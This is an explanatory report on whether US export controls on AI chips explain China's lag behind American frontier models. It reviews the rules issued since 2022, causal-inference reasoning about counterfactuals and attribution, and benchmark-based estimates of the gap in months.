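# How much of the US–China AI gap is due to export controls?

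## What do the export controls restrict, and why is their effect disputed?

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to supply China with advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips or the machines that make them, and it often refuses to grant one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, writes and enforces these export controls. Over the same period the best Chinese AI models have trailed the best American ones by some months. Analysts disagree about how much of that gap the controls explain, because the rules have changed often, some have been evaded, and nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without them.

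### Chips and compute

The chips at issue are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), processors originally designed to draw video-game images. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the core work of an AI model is multiplying large arrays of numbers. A GPU performs many of these multiplications at once. Data-centre GPUs add circuits dedicated to this task, and most also carry high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of very fast memory mounted beside the processor.

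Memory matters because a processor sits idle while it waits for data. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs doubled about every 1.4 years, while memory size and bandwidth took more than three years to double. Links between chips also matter because a large model runs across thousands of GPUs that must constantly exchange results. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the world's AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. The main Chinese alternative is Huawei's Ascend series.

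"Compute" means the processing power used for AI work. Developers use it for training, experiments and inference. Training sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, by running enormous amounts of data through it. Experiments are the many smaller runs in which researchers test methods before committing to a big one. Inference is running the finished model to answer users, and it needs more compute as the number of users and the length of the answers grow.

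A chip shortage can limit one of these uses without affecting another. After the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, it had to restrict access to the service through which other companies' software used the model. This was presumably due to a lack of compute for inference, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025). R1 scored well on tests, so a comparison of test scores would have missed any harm the shortage was doing.

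Training needs have grown quickly. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, on roughly 25,000 GPUs, and cites expert forecasts that a single frontier model will need millions of chips by 2030. It also argues that a country with far fewer chips overall can still match the leaders if it gives enough of them to one laboratory, so national totals are the wrong measure.

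Chips differ so much that counting them is misleading, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). One H100e is the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a chip introduced in 2022, when it does 8-bit arithmetic, which is fast but imprecise. The H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, has about 15% of that speed, so 100,000 H20s equal about 15,000 H100e. The unit ignores memory, and the H20 has more memory than the H100, so the 15% figure understates how well the H20 performs at inference.

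The count also omits software and engineering effort. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimated that matching a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200s, which are newer American chips, might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs. The larger cluster would use more electricity, and spreading the work across it would be harder.

### Models and their developers

A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given date. Outsiders can usually test only released models, so most comparisons concern the public frontier. The American companies that matter most here are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google, which makes Gemini.

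China's AI developers are more varied. DeepSeek is a Hangzhou laboratory led by Liang Wenfeng, who also founded the hedge fund that finances it. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, develops the Qwen models and has far more money than the start-ups. Moonshot AI is a Beijing start-up known for its Kimi models. Z.ai, also called Zhipu, makes the GLM models.

These Chinese developers have released many of their models with open weights, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run the models on their own machines. The three American companies keep their best models closed and sell access to them. Other developers can still acquire some of the abilities of a more capable closed model through distillation, which means training their own model on its outputs. This spares them from repeating all the work that produced those abilities. OpenAI and Anthropic try to prevent distillation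 of their models.

### The rules since 2022

American pressure on Chinese chipmaking began before the AI rules. In 2018, the United States started urging the Netherlands to stop the sale of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. These machines print the finest circuit patterns, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes them. According to AI Frontiers, US policy shifted in October 2022 from broad containment of China's technology to an explicit focus on AI. By then, officials had come to see large training runs as the route to better models.

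- 7 October 2022: BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) introduced licence requirements for high-performance chips, for computers containing them and for goods bound for Chinese supercomputers. The package also covered chipmaking tools and the help that Americans could give to advanced Chinese chip plants. A chip fell under the control only if both its arithmetic and its links to other chips were fast enough. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links and which it could sell to China freely.

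- 17 October 2023: BIS closed that route. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) dropped the test of link speed and added a threshold for performance density, roughly the speed a chip achieves per unit of area. Exceeding either the old performance threshold or the new one was now enough. Companies with headquarters in China also needed a licence wherever in the world they took delivery. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit under the new limits.

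- 2 December 2024: BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software tools. BIS also added 140 organisations, among them chip plants and toolmakers, to the Entity List, its register of parties that exporters may not supply without a licence.

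- January to May 2025: The outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into three tiers, according to AI Central. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

- 9 April 2025: The government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence for China. Nvidia (2025) took a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments. The restriction also caught the MI308, a comparable chip from Nvidia's American rival AMD, as Nellis and Freifeld, in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, reported.

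- Summer 2025: Washington reversed course. It began reviewing H20 licences in late July and granted some, though Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) disclosed on 27 August that the company had shipped nothing under them. President Trump confirmed that Nvidia would hand the government 15% of its revenue from these sales, according to Daily Sabah's *AI bellwether Nvidia still rides strong but shares retreat*.

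- December 2025 and January 2026: Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. The rule that followed took effect on 15 January 2026. For chips of this class it replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review, on conditions that the law firm Baker McKenzie lists: enough supply left for American buyers, independent testing in the United States, and checks on customers and remote users.

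- 31 May 2026: BIS issued guidance that the 2023 licence requirement still applied to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. As Quartz (2026) reported, the question was whether Chinese AI companies had been able to obtain high-end processors through operations in countries such as Malaysia.

- 19 November 2026: A rule on remote access came into force. Until then, a Chinese company could rent advanced chips in a foreign data centre without importing any. BIS (2026) presented the rule as bringing such rentals into line with the existing limits on physical shipments.

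Under the November rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This official measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, far fewer than a frontier training run needs. The rule counts linked data centres as one.

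Operators that already provide this much compute to Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for qualifying American-headquartered buyers. It formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule. The rule is interim and open to public comment until 19 January 2027. People who spoke to The Business Times for *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) said Chinese developers already expect it to delay models.

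This history makes it hard to treat the controls as one policy with one effect. For most of the period between October 2022 and April 2025, Chinese companies could legally buy at least one Nvidia chip designed to meet the limits then in force, and the chips they already had kept working when the rules changed. They could also rent compute abroad. A model released in any given month may therefore have been trained on chips bought under several versions of the rules, on compute rented abroad, or on both.

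The effect of the controls is also harder to judge because Washington's permission to sell the H200 to China did not lead to sales. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated that the relaxation could cut the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. Yet on 22 April 2026 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that no H200 had gone to China because Beijing would not allow the purchases, according to Eye on China's *Where Are They Now*. Nvidia's November 2026 forecast still assumed no revenue from data-centre compute in China for the following quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Some of China's chip shortage in 2026 is therefore Beijing's own choice, although Beijing might have chosen differently without earlier American restrictions to guard against.

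BIS has not defined success for the controls either. In 2022 it justified them by citing China's weapons programmes, military decision-making and human rights abuses. In December 2024 it listed two primary objectives, slowing China's development of advanced AI and impairing its domestic chip industry. Neither announcement specified how large an American lead the controls should secure. People who wanted the controls to keep China out of frontier AI altogether will therefore judge a lag of some months very differently from people who wanted any American lead.

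### One gap and two explanations

Brookings says China's top models remain behind the American frontier by "several months or more", and attributes Chinese labs' compute constraints to both the export controls and limited capital. Both sides of the policy debate accept that the gap is modest, but they draw opposite conclusions from it.

Critics argue that four years of restrictions should have achieved more. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) grants that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources, but notes that DeepSeek still released a high-performing model, which it attributes to better memory management and synthetic data (training material that models generate). AI Frontiers reached a similar conclusion about models in July 2025, but found that the limits on exports of chipmaking tools had badly hurt China's chip industry. Graylin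 and Rosenwasser argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026) that the United States cannot stop the spread of frontier AI through export controls. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who has an obvious commercial interest, has long complained that the controls encourage Chinese alternatives to his products (Fortune, 2025).

Supporters of the controls argue that China remained behind during the same months. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that the controls are one reason China's best chips are falling further behind America's, and that the widening gap matters more as frontier AI comes to depend on scale. James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, told The Cipher Brief that advancing the frontier takes more and more compute, while reaching any given level of capability takes less over time.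 On his account, a shortage of chips can prevent China from leading even if it keeps following closely.

The size of the gap does not show how much of it the controls caused. With unlimited access to chips, Chinese developers might have caught up by now, in which case the controls caused the lag of a few months. But they might equally have trailed by the same few months anyway, because they started later, had less money or found it easier to copy than to lead.

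## What does it mean to say that the controls caused part of the gap?

A claim that the controls caused part of the gap compares the gap that exists with the gap that would exist under some other policy. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, sets out the standard form of this comparison, which he credits to the statistician Donald Rubin. Take any unit *u*, such as a patient or a country. Let Y<sub>t</sub>(u) be its outcome under a treatment *t*, and Y<sub>c</sub>(u) its outcome under an alternative *c*. The effect of *t* on *u*, relative to *c*, is

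Y<sub>t</sub>(u) − Y<sub>c</sub>(u).

Here the unit is AI development in the two countries since October 2022, the treatment is the sequence of rules that the US government adopted, and the outcome is the capability gap in months at a chosen date. Suppose that Chinese models trail by eight months and would have trailed by three without the controls. The controls then caused five months of the gap. The three-month figure is the counterfactual, and the dispute is about its size. (These numbers are invented, like those in the other examples below.)

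The controls can widen the gap by speeding up American developers as well as by slowing Chinese ones. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, Nvidia has had more willing buyers than chips since 2022, so the chips that China could not buy went overwhelmingly to American customers. If that is right, an estimate of how much faster Chinese laboratories would have moved with more chips leaves out the controls' benefit to American developers.

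### The choice of alternative

Holland stresses that an effect is "always relative to another cause". People who argue about the controls seldom name the alternative they are comparing them with, yet the estimated effect of the controls can change in size or even sign depending on that alternative. In this invented case, the observed gap is again eight months.

| Alternative policy | Gap under the alternative | Effect of the actual policy, relative to it |
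|---|---|---|
| No controls from October 2022 | 3 months | 5 months longer |
| The October 2022 rules, never tightened | 5 months | 3 months longer |
| The actual rules, perfectly enforced | 11 months | 3 months shorter |

The estimated effect of the controls depends on the date from which they are assumed not to exist. AI Frontiers starts with the lithography restrictions in 2018, and estimates that SMIC would otherwise have received its first extreme ultraviolet machine in 2019. Allen (2025), in *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, treats the measures separately. He thinks it "possible, perhaps even likely" that the first cluster of a million AI chips would be built in China if the Biden administration had not blocked advanced AI chips. He also says that Chinese chipmakers might be at or near parity with the world's leaders if the first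 Trump administration had not blocked the lithography machines. He adds that Huawei launched an AI chip made by TSMC in mid-2019, before Nvidia sold one of the same manufacturing generation, and that American restrictions in 2020 then cut Huawei off from TSMC. Removing only the 2022 chip rules leaves the earlier damage to Chinese chipmaking in place, so it gives a smaller effect than removing all the controls since 2018.

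Even without American controls, Chinese developers might not have bought all the chips they could afford, as Beijing's resistance to H200 purchases shows. Graylin and Rosenwasser attribute that resistance to a wish to steer demand towards Chinese chips. Whether Beijing would have done this without controls depends, again, on when the baseline begins. Allen traces much of the Chinese leadership's drive for self-reliance to April 2018, when Washington acted against the telecoms company ZTE. A baseline that begins in October 2022 therefore includes that drive, but one that begins before April 2018 may not. China had, however, already published self-sufficiency targets for its chip industry in 2015.

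In the alternative where the 2022 rules stay as they were, Nvidia goes on selling China the A800 and H800, or successors with similarly slowed links. Sources disagree on how much this differs from having no controls. CSIS cites reporting by The Information, a technology news outlet, that these chips performed so close to the originals that Chinese buyers had almost no reason to smuggle. That would mean the 2022 rules did little until Washington tightened them in October 2023, and that nearly all of the effect came from the tightening. But CSIS also cites DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng as putting the penalty at two to four times the computing power for the same result, which would mean the original rules had already set Chinese developers back considerably.

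Perfect enforcement is a different sort of alternative because it keeps the rules but removes the leaks. Industry sources told CSIS that smugglers were moving H100s into China on a large scale by early 2024. AI Frontiers reports that a shell company working with Huawei had illegally obtained more than two million chips from TSMC by 2024. The gap is probably smaller than it would have been without those leaks. That comparison can help an official decide whether to hire more inspectors, but it does not measure what the controls have achieved.

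### Why nobody can measure the effect directly

Nobody can observe both outcomes on the same unit, which Holland calls the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". He describes two ways around it, both of which rest on untestable assumptions. One is to expose some of a large group of units to the treatment and the rest to the alternative, then compare averages. The other is to assume that a unit is stable enough for its earlier behaviour to stand in for what it would do now.

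Researchers can estimate some effects of the controls quite well when they have many products and destinations to compare. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper from the European Commission's research centre, uses monthly exports of 32 categories of semiconductor-related products from January 2017 to August 2024. It compares changes in trade for products and destinations affected by the US rules with changes for those that were not, a method called difference-in-differences. It estimates that the controls reduced US chip exports to China by 21%, while other economies' exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose by 66%. This method is not available for the capability gap, because there is only one China, one United States and one sequence of policies, and so no group of unaffected cases to average over. Other countries can serve as rough comparisons,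 but none both had China's resources and avoided the restrictions China faced.

The stability assumption is no sounder. A before-and-after comparison assumes that the mid-2022 gap would have persisted without controls, but OpenAI launched ChatGPT within weeks of the October 2022 rules, and the investment boom that followed would have changed the race even without the controls.

Timing causes two further problems. First, the gap also affects policy. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* describes the April 2025 restrictions on the H20 as a response to the DeepSeek model that had startled American markets that January. If Washington tightens the rules whenever China catches up, tighter rules will tend to coincide with a narrow gap even if they work. Second, companies act on rules they expect. Allen cites a Nikkei Asia report that the Chinese memory-chip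 maker YMTC began removing American technology from its production in 2019, with more than 800 people at the company and its suppliers working on this full time. No significant American control applied to YMTC then. A measurement taken before a rule comes into force may therefore already include some of the rule's effect.

### Confounders, mediators and responses

Since the effect of the controls can't be measured directly, researchers have to estimate it from the factors that shape the gap, and their results depend on how they treat each one. Holland classifies variables by whether they take their values before or after the treatment, which here is the export controls. The treatment may have changed the later variables but, anticipation aside, cannot have changed the earlier ones.

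China's pool of AI researchers in 2022 and the money its companies had by then predate the controls. They are confounders, because they affect model quality and are also tied to how many chips a developer holds, so any estimate of what chips contribute has to account for them. For example, DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had bought more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips by mid-2022, according to Financial Times reporting that CSIS cites, and only four other companies in China had as many. If DeepSeek then builds better models than laboratories with fewer chips, the reason may be the chips, or it may be the wealth and engineering skill that led High-Flyer to buy them early.

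The controls lengthen the gap largely by reducing the compute that Chinese developers hold today, which makes that compute a mediator. Treating it as a confounder and adjusting for it is a serious mistake, because the adjustment removes the main effect of the controls from the estimate. An analyst who did this might find that Chinese laboratories perform about as well as American ones would with the same compute, and wrongly conclude that the controls made no difference.

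Chinese developers and officials also react to the controls, and their reactions can shrink or enlarge the effect.

- Smuggling is the clearest case. CSIS found no public evidence of it on a large scale before October 2023, while the A800 and H800 were still legal.

- Efficiency research is partly a reaction. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found that Chinese papers on topics such as model compression and cheaper inference increased relative to American ones after the 2022 controls. But CSIS objects that every leading AI company pursues efficiency, and that High-Flyer was preoccupied with it before any controls existed. Only the additional work counts as a response.

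- Openness may be another. Jin and colleagues also looked at the weeks around four US policy dates, three of them export-control announcements and the fourth the CHIPS and Science Act. Developers in China's time zones increased their copying of language-model code on the sharing site GitHub by 0.143 copies per repository per week, against 0.012 for American ones. The evidence is suggestive at best, since the study inferred location from the hour of the day and assigned 18 of the 24 hours to China.

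- Distillation could have grown because chips were scarce, although copying a stronger model saves money for a developer with plenty of chips too.

- Investment may have fallen. Liang said in July 2024 that DeepSeek had no plans to raise money because its problem was the ban on chips, as CSIS recounts. If other developers reasoned likewise, some of China's lower spending on AI is a result of the controls, and an analyst who lists it as a rival explanation understates their effect. AI Frontiers raises the opposite possibility, on what it admits is weak evidence: the controls may have prompted state-owned companies to buy chips they did not need.

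Because of these reactions, two analysts can agree on every fact and still give different numbers. In the earlier example, the gap is eight months and would have been three without the controls. Suppose that the controls also pushed Chinese developers into extra distillation, and that without it the gap would now be ten months. One analyst might report the total effect of the controls, which is 8 − 3 = 5 months. Another might report their effect with distillation held at its no-controls level, which is 10 − 3 = 7 months. The difference is the two months that the extra distillation offset.

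The five-month figure is an estimate of what the controls did. The seven-month figure is an estimate of what they would have done if American companies had been able to block the additional copying, which matters to anyone considering a crackdown on distillation. The claim that Chinese models would be much further behind if they could not distil at all is about the value of distillation. To infer anything about the controls from it, one would also need to know how much distillation would have happened without them.

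### Level, trend and future

Writers on the controls often conflate how large the gap is now, whether it is growing or shrinking, and how large it will become. Graylin and Rosenwasser base their argument on the second. They write that three years of restrictions "did not open a durable Chinese gap; in fact, the gap narrowed", and suggest that the restrictions may have sped up the narrowing.

The controls can have a large, even growing, effect while the gap narrows. Suppose the gap fell from twelve months in 2023 to eight in 2026, but would have fallen from ten to three without the controls. Their effect then grew from two months to five. If the gap would have fallen from twelve to eight even without the controls, their effect was zero throughout. The observed trend is the same in both cases, so it isn't enough to determine whether the controls had an effect. For the same reason, a widening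 gap would not prove that the controls were working.

AI Frontiers reached a split verdict on chipmaking and models, but it used a different test for each. For chipmaking, it asked how far SMIC would have come with the machines it was denied. For models, it concluded that the controls "have not seriously slowed" Chinese progress because Chinese and American systems score similarly on benchmarks. That conclusion does not follow without an estimate of what Chinese developers would have scored with more chips. CSIS considers it "entirely possible" that China would already be ahead without the controls, since before they were imposed its leading companies were producing more AI patents than their American rivals and spending nearly as much on data centres. This is a reason to take a large effect seriously, but it is not an estimate of that effect.

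Claims about the controls' future effect are also separate from claims about their effect so far. In early 2025 CSIS expected the greatest impact to come with the next tenfold and hundredfold increases in compute. RAND wrote that limited capacity already restricted how many Chinese companies could work at the frontier and how many models they could train at once, and that the controls might "eventually bite harder". The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* projects that Huawei's output will drop from about 5% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2025 to 2% in 2027, even on generous assumptions about Huawei's factories. These forecasts could be right even if the controls have had no effect on the gap so far. It is also possible that the controls have had a large effect up to now, which will fade as Chinese chipmaking improves. The Internet Governance Project's *Running a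 Race Looking Backwards* (2026), which is critical of the controls, observes that the debate has already moved from whether they can contain China to "for how long" they can delay it.

### Why the shares need not add up to 100%

The shares of the gap caused by export controls, money and talent need not add up to 100%. Epidemiologists have long accepted this about the causes of disease. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) illustrates it with hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer: 1 case per 100,000 person-years among people who neither smoke nor drink, 3 among those who only drink, 4 among those who only smoke, and 12 among those who do both. For people who do both, removing smoking would cut the rate from 12 to 3, so smoking accounts for 75% of cases. Removing alcohol would cut it from 12 to 4, so alcohol accounts for 67%. These shares add up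 to 142% because some cases need both causes and are counted twice, and such sums have "no upper limit".

The same happens with the gap if a chip shortage and a money shortage interact. In the table below, the observed gap is eight months with both shortages, and it would be two months with neither. For simplicity, the controls are assumed to be the only cause of the chip shortage.

| | The two effects add | Either shortage is enough | Only the combination matters |
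|---|---|---|---|
| Gap with neither shortage | 2 months | 2 months | 2 months |
| Gap with one shortage, whichever it is | 5 months | 8 months | 2 months |
| Gap with both shortages | 8 months | 8 months | 8 months |
| Share of the gap that ending the chip shortage would remove | 37.5% | 0% | 75% |
| Share of the gap that ending the money shortage would remove | 37.5% | 0% | 75% |

A shortage of chips or a shortage of money might each be enough to cause six months of the gap, because a large training run needs both. Lifting the controls alone or greatly increasing investment alone would then change nothing, but doing both would cut the gap by six months. A critic could correctly say that the gap would be the same without the controls, but would be wrong to infer that money explains all of it. Alternatively, it might take both shortages to cause those six months, if a rich developer can get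 around the controls by renting chips abroad and a poor one can manage as long as chips are cheap and legal. Removing either shortage would then close 75% of the gap, so supporters of the controls and people who blame thin funding would both be right, even though the two shares add up to 150%.

Adopting a rule for dividing responsibility can make the shares add up to 100%. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) does this for a worker with lung cancer who had both smoked and handled asbestos. If only one exposure was active, it gets full responsibility. If both were active, they share responsibility equally, whether each would have been enough on its own or the cancer required both. This gives smoking 51.77%, asbestos 45.57% and background causes the remaining 2.66%.

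Their formula attributes 37.5% of the gap to the controls in all three columns of the table, even though lifting the controls would have cut the gap by three months, not at all, or by six months, depending on the column. The percentage therefore doesn't show how much lifting the controls would have cut the gap, which is what a policymaker would want to know. *Assessing Interactive Causes of an Occurred Outcome Due to Two Binary Exposures* (2026) makes the general point that estimating the effect of a cause and attributing an outcome to its causes are different questions and "can yield contrasting conclusions".

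The rule also depends on Luo and colleagues' assumptions that neither cause affects the other and that neither ever protects against the outcome. The chip controls probably violate these assumptions, since they may have reduced investment and may have pushed some developers into efficiency work that helped them.

Which cause seems to matter more can depend on what is compared. Rothman and Greenland describe a trait in fowl, yellow shanks, that requires both certain genes and a diet of yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several breeds sees the trait in only one of them and concludes that it is genetic. Another farmer, who keeps only the susceptible breed and varies its feed, concludes that the trait comes from diet. Someone who compares Chinese laboratories with one another is like the first farmer. The same American rules apply to all the laboratories, so the differences between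 them will seem to come from money and talent, no matter how much the rules hold them all back.

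## How large is the gap, and is it narrowing?

The eight-month gap in the earlier examples was hypothetical, though it happens to match one real measurement. Estimates for 2026 range from about six weeks to eleven months, partly because analysts use different tests and partly because they answer two different questions. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the best American model was as capable as the best Chinese model is now. The forward-looking gap is a forecast of how long Chinese developers will need to match today's best American model. "Months behind" usually refers to the backward-looking gap, which analysts can measure.

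### How scores become months

Testers score models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks such as exam questions or software bugs. To combine many benchmarks into one score, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, borrows a method from educational testing called item response theory. It treats each model as a student with ability θ and each task as an exam question with difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

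p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>).

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit the results of many models on many tasks. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time.

Under this formula, the odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal e<sup>θ − δ</sup>. When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in ability. CAISI rescales ability so that every 400 points multiply the odds by ten. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested V4 Pro, DeepSeek's new flagship, and scored it at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1260. The difference is 460 points, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high (10<sup>460/400</sup>).

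How large the gap looks depends on how hard the task is. The formula gives GPT-5.5 a 93% success rate on tasks where V4 Pro succeeds 50% of the time, and 61% where V4 Pro succeeds 10% of the time. But it gives GPT-5.5 only 99% where V4 Pro succeeds 90% of the time, so the two models look nearly equal on an easy benchmark.

CAISI measures the gap in months by finding when American models had the same ability as the Chinese model. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. A Chinese model rarely matches an American one exactly, so the analyst has to choose which American model to count from. Counting from the one just below it gives a longer gap than counting from the one just above. Analysts can instead fit a trend line to each country's best models and measure the distance between the lines. This makes the estimate less sensitive to individual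 releases, but it can also hide a real change of pace.

Gaps in percent are much harder to interpret. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the best American model 2.7% ahead in March 2026 and called the gap "effectively closed", according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research firm, put the gap at 15% early in the year and still at 9% in May. A percentage depends on where the scale has its zero, which is arbitrary. V4 Pro scores 37% below GPT-5.5 on CAISI's scale but only 6% below it on the index from Epoch AI, a research organisation, even though it scores close to GPT-5 on both.

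### Measurements up to mid-2026

Epoch AI's index covers the longest period. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, at which point the best models solve nearly everything and scores no longer separate them. The index combines old and new benchmarks using a version of the item response model that also estimates how sharply each benchmark's scores rise with ability. On this measure, using data up to late 2025, Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023 was American and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14.

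CAISI put V4 Pro eight months behind, but on the benchmarks that DeepSeek itself published, V4 Pro was about as good as American models only two months old. CAISI's next evaluation, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), found that Z.ai's June model performed about as well as GPT-5.2 overall, which put it six months behind. On cyber tasks, which test the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software, it performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which put it four months behind. Z.ai claimed a smaller gap in coding, placing GLM-5.2 between two Anthropic models that were three weeks and two months old.

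Some of the fall in the gap from eight months to six may come from a change in CAISI's tests, which makes it weaker evidence that China is catching up. The suite for V4 Pro included ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which V4 Pro scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. Abstract reasoning counted as one of five equally weighted domains. The suite for GLM-5.2 had no abstract-reasoning test.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), compares GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro with closed American models on cyber ability alone. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 matched models four months older and V4 Pro matched one five months older. In a simulated attack on a company network, a chain of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. UK AISI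 gives the network result less weight because it has few such exercises. Through most of 2025, it had measured lags of six to ten months for open-weight models.

| Measured by | Models | Tests | Backward-looking gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models, 2023 to late 2025 | Many benchmarks on one scale | 7 months on average, range 4–14 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro, April 2026 | Benchmarks of its own choice | About 2 months |
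| CAISI | V4 Pro, April 2026 | Nine benchmarks in five domains | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Nine benchmarks in four domains | About 6 months overall, 4 in cyber |
| UK AISI | V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 | Cyber only | 4–7 months |

### Private tests and saturated ones

The two-month and eight-month estimates of V4 Pro's gap come largely from different tests. In CAISI's evaluation, V4 Pro scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81% on SWE-Bench Verified, a public collection of real software bugs. On PortBench, a private CAISI benchmark in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers cannot train on tasks they have never seen, so if Chinese developers had tuned their models to public tests, we would expect a wider gap on private ones.

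The same results could also arise because PortBench, the private test, may be harder than the public one. Hard tests separate strong models from weaker ones more widely than easy tests do, whether or not any model was trained on the easy ones. GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, scored 73% on the public test and 41% on the private one, almost the same as V4 Pro.

Saturation is clearest in mathematics. On CAISI's three sets of school-competition problems, V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% and GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%. GLM-5.2 later scored 97.8% on one of them, while Mythos Preview, a much stronger Anthropic model, scored 95.0%, but the difference is well within the margin of error. CAISI also found that leaving out a prompt supplied by Z.ai lowered scores on these tests by 5–10%, more than the gap between most of the models. Such tests can no longer show who is ahead, and including many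 of them in a comparison makes the gap look small.

CAISI's use of private tests is open to objection because outsiders cannot inspect PortBench, and CAISI belongs to the Department of Commerce, which also writes the export controls. CAISI says it committed to its whole suite in advance and did not select benchmarks based on results, but the suite could still have favoured American strengths from the start. Epoch's index is better reassurance because it uses a different mix of tests. It scores V4 Pro at 149.2, just under GPT-5's 150.0.

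However, Epoch's scores suggest that V4 Pro was not the best Chinese model of its month. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.0 and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 scored 150.9, although the margins of error overlap. Kimi K2.6's score puts China five to six months behind in April 2026. CAISI's estimate of eight months is sound for V4 Pro but probably too long for China as a whole.

### The case of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The next day, Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Moonshot had published results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work (multi-step tasks done with software tools), and none tested cyber, biology or chemistry.

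*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), is the most careful public attempt to estimate the gap in months from K3's results. It applies the same methods to two indexes, one from Epoch and the other from Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models for their users.

| Kimi K3's gap | Artificial Analysis index | Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|
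| Backward-looking, from the nearest American models | 1.2–1.6 months | 4.4–5.3 months |
| Backward-looking, from trend lines | 2.9 months | 6.1 months |
| Forward-looking | Not calculated | 8.6–11 months |

The two indexes disagree because they weight abilities differently. Agentic and short coding tasks, which are K3's strengths, make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. scaling01 regards that index as a measure of everyday usefulness, not general ability. A company choosing a coding assistant might care more about the six-week gap. The broader index is better for judging how the controls have affected Chinese AI as a whole, because a developer can close the gap on a few popular tasks by concentrating on them.

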